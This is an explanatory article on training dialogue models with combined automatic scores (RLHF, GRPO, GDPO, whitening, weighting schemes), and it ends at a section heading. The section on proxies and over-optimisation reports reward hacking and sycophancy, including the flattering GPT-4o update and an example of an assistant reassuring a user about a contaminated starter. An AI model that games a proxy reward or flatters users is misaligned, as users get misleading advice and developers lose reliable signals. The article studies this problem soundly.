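# Training dialogue models on combined automatic scores instead of human ratings

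## How a dialogue model is trained on a reward, and what "without human raters" means

A dialogue model is a program that reads a conversation and produces the next reply. Widely used ones, such as the models behind ChatGPT, are large language models. These are neural networks that developers first train to predict the next word across a vast body of text, then train further to answer people usefully. Part of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces replies, each reply receives a number called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make replies with high rewards more likely.

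In the best-known form of this training, the reward is based on the judgments of people who compared replies and marked the better one. Collecting these judgments is slow and expensive. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), lists the cost of large-scale annotation among the method's main limitations. Developers can instead use software to compute the reward, typically by combining several automatic scores into one training signal, called a composite reward. An automatic score is a number that software gives to a reply or a conversation without a person rating it at that moment. A model trained on a composite reward will usually learn to raise it, but it is harder to establish whether the model's conversation also improves.

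### Replies as actions, scores as rewards

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) applies these terms to text. The situation is the user's message plus whatever the model has written so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the language model itself. At each step the model picks one token, from about 32,000 in the LLaMA models, and appends it to the text, repeating until the reply ends.

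Much of the literature uses a coarser formulation, which treats each whole reply as a single action with one reward and each prompt as independent. This keeps the mathematics simple but ignores the effect of a reply on what the user says next. A clarifying question may look like a poor answer on its own but lead to a much better one two turns later. A reward for the whole conversation can reflect that, but the algorithm then has to work out from a single number which of perhaps ten replies contributed to it.

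One reason to train a model on a reward instead of having it imitate good replies is that nobody can write down some goals, such as being funny, as a formula, as Chaudhari and colleagues point out. Liu and colleagues add that people often find it much easier to say which of two replies is better than to write an ideal one.

### The RLHF pipeline

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns such comparisons into a reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the recipe that later work treats as canonical. In it, OpenAI presented InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the training had three steps.

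1. Supervised tuning. The contractors wrote example replies, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
2. Comparisons and a reward model. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine replies from best to worst. Nine ranked replies yield 36 pairs. A second network, the reward model, learned from these pairs to output a single number for any prompt and reply.
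3. Reinforcement learning. The tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and the algorithm adjusted the policy to raise the scores.

The reward model rests on a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

Here x is the conversation so far, A and B are two candidate replies, and r(x, A) is the reward model's number for reply A. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two replies have equal rewards, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers A. If A's reward is one point higher, the chance is about 73%, and if it is two points higher, about 88%. Training adjusts r until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible. The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards,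 so the zero point is arbitrary. OpenAI set it by shifting the scale until the contractors' own example replies averaged zero. The recorded choices are also noisy, since the contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons.

In the last step the policy could chase the reward model's number without limit, and a reward model is reliable only for replies similar to those it learned from. The usual objective therefore includes a charge for moving away from the starting point:

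maximise E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

E stands for an average over the training prompts x and the replies y that the policy gives to them. π is the policy in training, and π_ref is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model from step one. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. Here it is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over replies that the policy writes, and it is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. The positive number β sets how much reward the policy loses for drifting from the reference model. With β at 0.1, a reply that has become twenty times as probable as it was under the reference model loses about 0.3 points of reward, since the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

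According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), this KL penalty was first used on dialogue agents well before large language models became popular, and most RLHF implementations use it as of 2026. A high β keeps the text coherent but slows improvement, while a low β lets the policy drift toward replies that the reward model can't score reliably.

### Four ways to use a score

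OpenAI used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train InstructGPT. PPO compares each reply's reward with the reward predicted by a separate network, the value model, and makes the tokens in replies that score higher than predicted more probable. It also clips the ratio between each token's new and old probabilities, which removes the incentive to change the policy a lot in a single update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

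Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value model. In that paper, the policy answers the same question 64 times, and each answer's reward is measured relative to the group by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A reply that scores 6 in a group with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 gets +1.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), a classification loss on pairs of replies is enough to make the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to the reference model. An automatic score can determine which reply in each pair counts as preferred before this training begins.

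In best-of-n, the model generates n replies to a prompt, the scorer grades them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This doesn't change the model. Liu and colleagues warn that a larger n also makes it easier to find a reply that scores well because of the scorer's mistakes.

All four procedures work on numbers or rankings, wherever they come from. PPO, for example, runs the same way whether its reward is the output of a reward model built from 33,000 ranked prompts or a count of repeated phrases, so it is technically easy to replace human ratings with computed scores.

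### Three scores for one reply

Suppose a user writes that their sourdough starter smells of nail-polish remover and asks whether it is dead.

A quality score rates whether the reply itself is fluent, specific, and free of repetition and abuse. "Sourdough bread has a crisp crust and an open, faintly sour crumb" would score well, although it ignores the question. A compatibility score rates how well the reply fits the conversation so far. On this score, "Oh no, that smell is a nasty surprise; how long has it been like that?" would score highest. An answer-satisfaction score estimates whether the user got what they asked for or was pleased with the reply. Here, the highest score would go to "It's probably just hungry: throw most of it out and feed the rest flour and water twice a day."

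These three names are not standard terms. The usual terms in published work are "composite reward" and "multi-objective reward", and each project divides up the desirable properties differently. Ordinary RLHF also requires weighing one property against another, but the weighting is less visible. OpenAI's contractors put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked replies for training, yet the company asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A single ranking includes some weighting of these properties even if nobody states it. A composite reward has the modest advantage that its designer must write the weights down.

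### What "without human raters" can mean

The phrase has at least four meanings, which differ in where human judgement enters.

In the strictest sense, "without human raters" means that no human label appears anywhere in the scoring. A program that counts repeated phrases meets this standard. A checker that compares the answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution nearly meets it, and training with such a checker is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. DeepSeekMath did train a reward model, but its labels came from a rule about whether the answer was correct, not from anyone's opinion of the response. Liu and colleagues stress that this approach applies only where someone can verify the output objectively, and that it does not directly capture helpfulness, safety or tone. It therefore leaves out most of what matters in open conversation.

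In a weaker sense, "without human raters" means that nobody supplies new labels while the model trains, although the scorers learned from old ones. A toxicity classifier normally fits this meaning, since it learned from texts that people labelled. The final step of standard RLHF fits it too. In InstructGPT, that step used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, and the human judgement came from the reward model, which was trained on earlier ratings. Those ratings become less reliable as the policy changes and produces replies unlike the ones the raters saw, so the InstructGPT recipe allows for collecting new comparisons on the current best policy and training a new reward model on them.

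Developers may also replace paid ratings with signals from users' behaviour, such as a thumbs-up, a thank-you, a rephrased question or an abandoned conversation. People are still judging the replies, but without instructions and often without knowing it. The InstructGPT paper acknowledges that its contractors had not written the users' prompts and could misread what a user wanted. A decent argument for using behaviour instead is that users know what they wanted, though they may not know whether the answer was true.

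Finally, in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a large language model, called an LLM judge, supplies the comparisons or scores. An influential example is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. A model critiques and revises its own replies according to a list of written principles. A model, rather than a person, then picks the better of two replies, and these choices become the labels for further training. But a capable chat model can serve as a judge largely because earlier training on human preferences shaped what it treats as a good answer, so the method still depends indirectly on human ratings. Liu and colleagues observe that many systems also keep some human supervision to maintain quality.

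Most published dialogue systems depend on human judgement in one of these indirect ways. InstructGPT and the assistants that followed its recipe optimise against scorers built from past comparisons. Constitutional AI relies on a judge model, and so do the many open projects that train on UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI-generated ratings. The examples closest to the strict meaning are mostly in mathematics and coding. A composite reward can also mix sources, such as a repetition counter that uses no human labels, a compatibility classifier trained on old ratings and a satisfaction estimate fitted to users' clicks. To check a claim that such a system needs no human raters, a reader has to examine each score separately.

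### Proxy, reward hacking and over-optimisation

Every score described so far is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want. Reward hacking ordinarily means raising the reward in ways that do not improve, or that damage, what the reward was meant to measure.

Suppose the sourdough assistant's satisfaction score was trained on conversations in which users said thank you. People tend to thank an assistant that reassures them. If a user reports pink streaks in the starter, a sign of contamination, "It sounds wonderfully lively, keep going!" gets a higher score than "Throw it away and start again", and training makes the cheerful reply more likely. A somewhat similar case occurred in April 2025, when an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely flattering. Lambert recounts that it praised a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, and notes that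 preference data overweighting supportiveness can reinforce such behaviour.

Researchers have proposed different exact definitions of reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy and a true reward hackable if there are two policies such that switching from one to the other raises the expected proxy and lowers the expected true reward. The sourdough score is hackable by this definition because one can imagine a policy that differs from an honest one only in encouraging owners of pink starters. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking by its outcome. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the original model's behaviour, and defines reward hacking as occurring when the policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the original model did. By this definition, an assistant that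 misleads one baker but has learned to help nine others better might not be reward hacking. The outcome-based definition is more useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, but a good average can hide serious harm to a few users.

Over-optimisation is training past the point where a rising proxy reward still brings real improvement. Skalse and colleagues describe how the proxy and true reward typically rise together for a while, then the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Someone who watches only the training score sees steady progress. Liu and colleagues report that over-optimised language models can produce repetitive, long-winded or stylistically exaggerated text that gets high scores from the reward model but doesn't please readers. Lambert considers the problem unavoidable in RLHF, because a learned reward is at best an approximation of what people want. The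 KL penalty discourages the policy from moving towards bad replies with high scores, but it doesn't correct the scores.

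## How the scores are computed and combined

A composite reward can favour bad replies because one of its component scores is inaccurate, or because the rule that combines the scores ranks replies badly even when each score looks reasonable.

Suppose a user writes that an airline has cancelled their flight and asks whether they get their money back. The policy produces three candidate replies:

- Reply A is a plain, correct answer: "Yes. The airline cancelled, so you can have a full refund instead of another flight."
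- Reply B offers warm sympathy and no answer: "Oh no, I'm so sorry! What an awful day, and you're handling it so well."
- Reply C is a fluent remark about refunds: "Refund policies are an important part of modern air travel, and they differ from carrier to carrier."

| Reply | Quality | Compatibility | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

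These numbers are invented, and so are the sample replies below that show how a scorer can fail.

### Scoring the reply as text

The cheapest quality score comes from a language model's own probabilities. The input is the reply, usually with the conversation before it, and the output is the average log-probability per token:

quality(x, y) = (1/T) · Σ ln p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here x is the conversation, T is the number of tokens in the reply, and y_t is the token at position t. An average of −2 means the model gave the tokens a typical probability of about 14%. The model can be trained on ordinary text without ratings. Garbled grammar lowers the score, but so does any detail that is hard to predict, such as a flight number or a sum of money. A generic reply such as "I'm not sure, but I hope you have a great day!" would therefore score highly.

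A repetition counter needs no training data. It can list every run of three words in a reply and output the share that occurred earlier in the same reply. "I am sorry. I am sorry. I am sorry." contains seven such runs, of which only three are distinct, so 57% are repeats. The counter misses repetition that is reworded. "Refunds depend on the airline. It is the airline that decides refunds. Whether you get a refund is up to your airline" makes one point three times without repeating any three-word run.

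A toxicity classifier estimates the probability that readers would find the reply abusive. Developers train it on human-labelled comments. It can miss a politely worded insult, such as "Perhaps let a grown-up book the next one."

DeepMind used a more specific version for Sparrow, a dialogue agent trained to follow 23 written rules (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*). Sparrow's rule model takes a whole conversation and one rule, such as a ban on threatening statements, and outputs the probability that the agent broke the rule. To collect training data for the rule model, DeepMind had people try to make the agent break a particular rule and then report whether it had.

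Small learned graders are meant to judge replies more broadly. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces one called PrefBERT, which takes a reference answer followed by the policy's reply and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 such pairs, each with a rating s from 1 to 5. They rescaled each rating to (s − 1)/4, so a 4 became 0.75, and minimised the squared error of the predictions.

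PrefBERT has only 150 million parameters. Its small size saves a lot of computation in GRPO, which scores a group of replies for every prompt. But PrefBERT needs a good reference answer for every training prompt, and its input doesn't include the user's question. If the reference for the flight question described an outdated rule, the reply "The airline only owes you a voucher" could score well by agreeing with it.

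### Scoring the fit with the conversation

Developers can train a compatibility classifier without human ratings. From logged conversations, they take the reply that really came next as a positive example and a reply from some other conversation as a negative one. The classifier's input is a conversation and a candidate reply, and its output is the probability that the candidate is the true next reply. With equal numbers of true and random replies, the best possible classifier outputs

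P(true | x, y) = p(y | x) / ( p(y | x) + p(y) )

where p(y | x) is the probability of reply y after conversation x, and p(y) is its probability across all conversations. A reply that is ten times as common after this conversation as it is in general gets 10/11, or 0.91. "I'm not sure" is about equally common everywhere and gets about 0.5, so this score offsets the preference for stock phrases that a likelihood score has.

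The negative examples are the weakness because a random reply is nearly always off topic, so a classifier can do well in training by checking little more than the topic. Reply C is on topic and would probably pass. Glaese and colleagues used random replies for a similar but narrower purpose when training Sparrow. They added one as a distractor to each set of replies that people had compared, to help the preference model penalise off-topic answers.

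Embedding similarity needs no classifier. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with related meanings get similar lists. The score is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the conversation and the reply, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Embedding models are trained on large text collections, often on pairs that belong together, such as questions and their answers. A reply can easily score high by restating the question without answering it, as in "You want to know whether you get your money back for a cancelled flight."

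Other similarity scores compare the reply with a reference answer instead of the conversation. BERTScore matches the two texts' embeddings token by token, and ROUGE-L measures the longest series of words they share in the same order. Li and colleagues trained two Qwen models, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, to raise one score or the other, then had GPT-4 rate their answers from 1 to 5. The smaller model's average rating fell from 3.21 before training to 2.47 with BERTScore and 2.62 with ROUGE-L. The larger model's average fell from 3.59 to 3.49 and 3.37, respectively. With PrefBERT as the reward, the two averages rose to 3.74 and 3.98. The prompts were questions and instructions, not conversations, and the judge was itself a model, but the smaller model's losses are too large to dismiss.

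A contradiction check uses a natural language inference model, trained on sentence pairs that people have labelled. The model takes one statement from earlier in the conversation and one from the reply, and outputs the probabilities that the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The compatibility score can then be one minus the highest contradiction probability over all pairs of statements. In the flight example, "Since you cancelled the booking yourself" would get a low score. "Every case is different, so it really depends" would score close to 1 because it asserts almost nothing.

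### Scoring whether the user got an answer

*Turn-Level User Satisfaction Estimation in E-commerce Customer Service* (Liang, Takanobu and colleagues, 2021) presents a satisfaction predictor for customer service requests such as refunds and receipts. The predictor uses the conversation up to a given turn, along with features such as the type of request, to estimate a rise or fall in satisfaction. The running total of these changes is the current score. The training labels covered only whole conversations, 840 satisfied and 454 dissatisfied, so the researchers drew one of each kind at a time and gave the predictor a reward of 1 if the satisfied one ended with the higher total and −1 otherwise. The trained predictor ranked a random satisfied conversation above a random dissatisfied one about 86% of the time.

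That figure probably overstates how well the predictor would work as a training reward. The researchers designed it to decide which customers to pass to human staff, so it had to compare customers with different problems. When they removed the text of the conversation from the input, the 86% fell only to 83%. When they removed the type of request, it fell to 78%, so much of the score depends on what the customer asked for. GRPO compares several replies to the same message, so the type of request is the same for all of them and can't help rank them. The predictor could also score empty promises too highly. A reply such as "I've marked your refund as urgent, and a colleague will call within the hour" may end the conversation happily even if nobody ever calls.

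Another satisfaction score measures the sentiment of the user's next message. A sentiment classifier, typically trained on reviews or posts with ratings or labels, outputs the probability that the message is positive. Somebody has to write that message during training, so developers often use a second language model as a simulated user. "Good news, your refund is already on its way!" would get a delighted response whether or not it was true. A correct "no" could score low because the user may be angry with the airline and sound angry with the assistant.

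Clicks on thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are similarly noisy, and most users never click. In *Quark Medical Alignment*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to filter and interpret clicks from users of a medical assistant at Alibaba, then turned them into pairs of better and worse replies.

Developers can also use an LLM judge to assess whether the reply answered the question. The judge takes the conversation, the reply and a set of instructions, and usually outputs a yes or no, or a mark on a scale. An off-the-shelf judge needs no new training data. Li and colleagues note that LLM judges tend to give long responses higher marks, which probably inflated the marks of verbose models in their experiments. An invented detail, such as "You must claim within 21 days on form R-7, or the airline keeps your fare", could also lead a judge to mark a reply too highly.

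A rubric splits the judgement into smaller questions, so a well-written reply that leaves out the answer is less likely to score highly. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric for LongCat-Flash, a language model from the Chinese company Meituan. A judge model marks each criterion as met or not met, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met, or zero if the reply fails any essential criterion. If "states whether a refund is due" were an essential criterion, B and C would both get zero.

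Xu and colleagues break medical replies down further, into single factual claims. Their system retrieves evidence for each claim, and two judges decide whether the evidence supports it. This method would be much more likely to catch a false 21-day deadline than a single overall mark would, provided that retrieval found the right source.

### Adding, multiplying and taking the minimum

After computing the scores, a developer needs a rule for combining them. The table shows five rules applied to the flight replies, where q is quality, c is compatibility and s is satisfaction.

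| Rule | Formula | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with equal weights | (q + c + s) / 3 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.67 | B |
| Sum of standardised scores | z_q + z_c + z_s | −0.93 | 0.71 | 0.22 | B |
| Product | q · c · s | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.16 | B |
| Minimum | min(q, c, s) | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | A and B tie |
| Compatibility floor of 0.7 | (q + s) / 2 if c ≥ 0.7 | 0.65 | below floor | 0.55 | A |

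The weighted sum is the most common choice. In general form, it is

R = w_q·q + w_c·c + w_s·s

A gain in one score can make up for a loss in another, and the weights determine how large the gain must be. With equal weights, B's charm outweighs its failure to address the question. A can win with other weights. For example, weights of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 give totals of 0.73, 0.71 and 0.69. But A wins only if compatibility gets more than about 56% of the total weight and quality gets less than about 20%, and a developer would be unlikely to choose such weights without already knowing which reply should win.

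Developers have often set the weights by hand, as Jiwei Li and colleagues did for three dialogue rewards in 2016. *Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) instead describes a search, in six domains, for the best balance between completing the user's task and keeping the dialogue short. Its method reduced the number of training dialogues the search needed. Such a search requires an outside measure of which balance is best, and open conversation has no such measure.

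The stated weights also don't match the scores' actual influence. Bai and colleagues show that each score influences a raw sum in proportion to its standard deviation, a measure of how widely the score varies. Across the flight replies, the standard deviation is 0.11 for quality and 0.27 for satisfaction, so equal weights give satisfaction about two and a half times as much influence.

Standardising removes this difference. It replaces each score by

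z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

so that every score has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Sparrow's developers had to do something of this kind in 2022. Their preference model produced scores on an open-ended scale, while their rule model produced probabilities between 0 and 1. Glaese and colleagues standardised each with a running mean and standard deviation before adding them, and included programmed rewards for valid and concise replies. Both models had learned from human ratings, so Sparrow is an early example of combining scores but not of doing without raters.

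Standardising the scores within the group of three flight replies makes the ranking worse. A's quality is only 0.15 below the group's average, but this becomes −1.39 because quality varies so little among the three. Satisfaction varies widely, so C's satisfaction, which is 0.35 below average, becomes only −1.31. A therefore loses slightly more for its plain style than C loses for failing to answer, and A, the correct reply, drops to last place. A running mean and standard deviation, like Sparrow's, would be less likely to exaggerate a small gap, because they are calculated from many earlier replies.

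Multiplying the scores penalizes low ones more heavily than adding them does. Raising a score from 0.2 to 0.3 multiplies the result by 1.5, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.125, and a single zero makes the whole reward zero. The scores must therefore not be negative, and zero has to mean complete failure. B still wins the flight example because none of its scores is very low.

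Sparrow used a product to choose among eight candidate replies when answering users:

R = σ( preference − average preference ) · ( rule_1 · rule_2 · … · rule_n )^(1/n)

Each rule term is the probability that the reply follows that rule, and σ is the same function as in the reward model's formula for paired comparisons. The exponent 1/n softens the penalty for breaking a rule. With 23 rules, a reply that almost certainly breaks one of them (0.01) and almost certainly follows the rest (0.99) still has a rule factor of 0.81.

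Taking the minimum makes a reply's reward equal to its lowest score, so a policy can't make up for irrelevance with better prose. But it ignores the other scores and treats 0.6 as meaning the same thing on every scale. In the flight example, A's lowest score (satisfaction) and B's (compatibility) are both 0.60, so a tiny error in either would decide the winner.

### Thresholds and Lagrange multipliers

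A threshold makes one score a requirement, so high values on the other scores cannot make up for a low one. A compatibility floor of 0.7 excludes B, and A then beats C on the mean of the other two scores, 0.65 to 0.55. Any floor above 0.60 and up to 0.80 gives the same result. The result still depends on the compatibility classifier. If it had given B 0.75, B would have passed the 0.7 floor and ranked first.

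A rule that discards replies works well for best-of-n, but reinforcement learning usually needs a reward that changes smoothly. Developers can therefore state the floor as a constraint on the policy's average behaviour:

maximise E[ (q + s)/2 ] subject to E[ c ] ≥ 0.7

A Lagrange multiplier, λ, turns the constraint into part of the reward:

R = (q + s)/2 + λ · (c − 0.7)

λ acts as a price on compatibility. Training raises it while the policy's average compatibility is below 0.7 and lowers it, though never below zero, while the average is above:

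λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (0.7 − average c) )

where η sets the size of each adjustment. According to Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, a 2023 method called Safe RLHF updates multipliers during training to maximise helpfulness under safety constraints. Other researchers have used multipliers to stop a proxy score from rising beyond the range in which it is useful.

Constraining the average compatibility doesn't set a minimum for each reply. With the reward above, reply B gets the highest reward in the flight example when λ is below about 1.17, and reply C gets the highest when λ is above that. Reply A never gets the highest reward. The policy can meet the constraint without ever answering the user, by giving reply B two-thirds of the time and reply C one-third. Its compatibility then averages exactly 0.70, and the mean of its other two scores averages 0.78, well above A's 0.65.

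Charging each reply for its own shortfall avoids this:

R = (q + s)/2 − λ · max( 0, 0.7 − c )

The penalty is now 0.1λ for B and zero for A and C, so A ranks first when λ exceeds 2.5. For a property that every reply must have, such as not encouraging self-harm, a shortfall penalty is much closer to what a developer wants than a limit on the average.

### GDPO: standardising each reward before adding

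GRPO standardises rewards within the group of replies to one prompt, and developers with several rewards commonly add them up first. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA, January 2026) showed that adding rewards before standardising them discards information. Its simplest case has two replies and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, such as one for a correct answer and one for a correct format.

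1. Suppose the first reply earns neither reward and the second earns one. The totals are 0 and 1, and their mean is 0.5. The deviations from the mean are −0.5 and 0.5, and the standard deviation, computed with n − 1, is 0.707. Dividing gives −0.707 and 0.707. These standardised values, called advantages, determine how strongly training discourages or encourages each reply.
2. Suppose the second reply earns both rewards instead. The totals are 0 and 2, the deviations are −1 and 1, and the standard deviation is 1.414. The advantages are again −0.707 and 0.707.

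GRPO thus encourages a reply that succeeds in both respects no more strongly than one that succeeds in a single respect. GDPO, short for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization, standardises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results:

A_k = (r_k − mean of r_k) / (standard deviation of r_k)

A_sum = w_1·A_1 + … + w_n·A_n

When the totals are 0 and 1, one reward contributes −0.707 and 0.707. The other doesn't vary, because neither reply earned it, so it contributes nothing. When the totals are 0 and 2, both rewards contribute −0.707 and 0.707, so the sums are −1.414 and 1.414. A last step standardises the sums across the whole training batch, which keeps their overall size stable as developers add rewards and preserves the two-to-one ratio between the cases.

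When the two rewards have equal weights, GDPO still doesn't separate three replies that each earn exactly one of them, although Liu and colleagues suggest that it does. Any reply that earns the first reward misses the second, so the two sets of standardised values are exact opposites and cancel when added.

For flight replies A, B and C, GRPO applied to the raw sum gives advantages of −0.39, 1.37 and −0.98. GDPO's sums before its batch step are −0.93, 0.71 and 0.22, as shown in the table of rules. Training with GDPO would therefore encourage C, which GRPO would discourage. With the n − 1 formula, all six values are about 18% smaller. Preserving more distinctions between replies helps only if those distinctions matter to the user, and A's lower quality score mostly reflects its plain style.

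The rewards in the NVIDIA experiments were easier to trust. On a test of calling software tools, GDPO raised the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to 32.8%, compared with 30.2% for GRPO, and correct formatting to 80.7%, compared with 76.3%. In mathematics, the researchers rewarded correct answers and answers of at most 4,000 tokens. Before either kind of training, a small DeepSeek model solved 29.8% of problems from AIME, a hard competition. It solved 29.4% after GDPO and 23.1% after GRPO. GDPO therefore kept accuracy about the same while cutting the share of overlong answers from 91.5% to 6.5%.

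The same experiments show that changing a reward's weight can have little effect on what the policy prioritizes. When the researchers reduced the weight on length from 1 to 0.5 for a larger DeepSeek model, the share of overlong answers hardly changed, because the length limit was so much easier to satisfy than correctness that the policy still met it. A gate, which gave the length reward only if the answer was also correct, worked better. With GDPO, accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

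A gate's reliability depends on the score that controls it. In mathematics, a program can compare the answer with a known solution. In the flight example, if a developer rewarded quality only when satisfaction reached 0.6, B would pass with its satisfaction score of 0.85.

### Correlated scores

Scores meant to measure different things often rise and fall together. A long, polished reply may get high scores from both a quality grader and a satisfaction judge for the same reason, so adding the two scores rewards polish twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) describes this as counting the shared variation once for every score that contains it. If two identical scores have weights of 1.0 and 0.3, adding them is equivalent to using one score with a weight of 1.3.

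Whitening is the standard statistical correction. It transforms a set of correlated scores into uncorrelated ones that stay as close as possible to the originals:

A_white = w^T · Σ^(−1/2) · A

A is the list of standardised scores, w is the list of weights, and Σ is the table of correlations between the scores. A developer who wants to maximise the weighted sum of the scores themselves doesn't need to correct for these correlations. Whitening, which removes them, makes sense if a weight of 0.3 on length, for example, is meant to apply only to the part of length that the other scores don't predict.

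The correction can turn a reward into a penalty. If two scores have weights a and b, where a is larger, the score weighted b gets a negative effective weight once their correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²). For weights of 1.0 and 0.3, that threshold is 0.55. At a correlation of 0.98, the effective weights are 2.94 and −2.01, so training pushes the second score down. Olaleye and colleagues observed this in a mathematics run with two nearly identical rewards, where the reward for correct format fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

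In the tool-calling runs with three rewards, the whitened method reached a composite training reward 3.8% higher than GDPO's and was ahead in all seven repetitions. But its accuracy on held-out problems was no better and possibly slightly worse.

Bai and colleagues also whiten rewards when training LongCat-Flash, but only among scores that apply to the same task. For general writing, these are length, a preference model's score and the rubric. Before whitening, they compress large gaps between replies' scores. Without this step, standardising can give one reply disproportionate influence. For example, if only one of 16 replies earns a binary reward, its standardised reward is about 3.9, while each of the others gets about −0.26. They report that compressing and whitening together improved instruction following and writing.

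CorrGRPO makes a smaller change. It keeps GRPO's raw sum of rewards and replaces only the divisor:

A_i = ( R_i − mean of R ) / ( √( Σ_l Σ_m ρ_lm ) + ε )

R_i is the total reward of reply i, ρ_lm is the correlation between rewards l and m within the group, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. GRPO's divisor also depends on how the rewards vary together, but a reward on a large scale can dominate it. In an example from Hu and colleagues, one of three rewards accounts for 91% of the total under the square root, although it is almost unrelated to the other two. In CorrGRPO, every reward that varies makes the same base contribution to the divisor. Rewards that rise together make the divisor larger and the update smaller, whatever their scales.

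All replies in a group share the same divisor, so CorrGRPO never changes their order. It changes how much each group counts in training relative to other groups. For the flight replies, the advantages become −0.10, 0.34 and −0.24, and B still has the highest. The size of the advantages now depends on the scale of the scores. Scoring everything out of 100 instead of 1 would make them about 100 times larger but leave GRPO's unchanged.

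Hu and colleagues tested CorrGRPO on programming, tool use and resistance to malicious instructions, not on open conversation. On one set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with CorrGRPO solved 24.1% at the first attempt, compared with 15.8% after GRPO and 16.2% after GDPO. But a smaller share of its programs ran without crashing than with either alternative.

### Scores that saturate early

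A policy rarely learns everything at the same speed. It may stop repeating itself within a few dozen training steps but take far longer to learn to answer questions well. Once it stops repeating itself, the repetition score is almost the same for every reply, and the small remaining differences are mostly noise.

GDPO amplifies this noise because it rescales every score to the same spread. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four replies in which one score has saturated and varies by only ±0.05. Standardising turns those differences into ±1.41, nearly as large as the ±1.73 from a score that still carries information, and the top two replies swap places.

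Their remedy, stage-aware weighting, recalculates the weights at every training step from each score's coefficient of variation:

CV_k = (standard deviation of score k) / (mean of score k)

w_k = CV_k / (CV_1 + … + CV_n)

The method gives little weight to a score that is high and nearly uniform across replies, and more to one that still varies widely. Developers can apply the weights to raw rewards in GRPO or to standardised rewards in GDPO, where the method also multiplies the weights by the number of scores to keep the total at its usual size. The weights depend only on means and standard deviations, so they take almost no extra computation.

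If the three flight replies made up the whole batch, the weights would be 0.16 for quality, 0.21 for compatibility and 0.63 for satisfaction. GDPO's sums for A, B and C would change from −0.93, 0.71 and 0.22 to −0.16, 1.72 and −1.56. Differences in quality count for less, so A moves back above C, which is an improvement. But B moves much further ahead, because most of the weight is now on satisfaction, which overrates it. The method treats variation as a sign of useful information, but a satisfaction estimate can vary a lot because it is unreliable.

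The coefficient of variation also needs a meaningful zero. A reward model learned from comparisons has none, and adding 10 to all its outputs would shrink the coefficient. He and colleagues suggest measuring from the lowest value in the batch then, but this can make the weights depend heavily on one very bad reply. On tool calling, where a program can check the answers, their method improved overall accuracy modestly, by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points across two model sizes and both algorithms.

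The Alibaba medical system from Xu and colleagues also adjusts its weights during training, based on how much difficulty the policy still has with an objective, how great the safety risk is, and how far one score duplicates another. It keeps the statistics used to standardise the scores fixed, so that the scales don't shift as the policy changes. But changing weights make the total reward harder to interpret, because it can rise either when the replies improve or when weight shifts toward scores that are already high. Developers who use them have to track each component score separately.

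## What theory predicts when a proxy score is maximised

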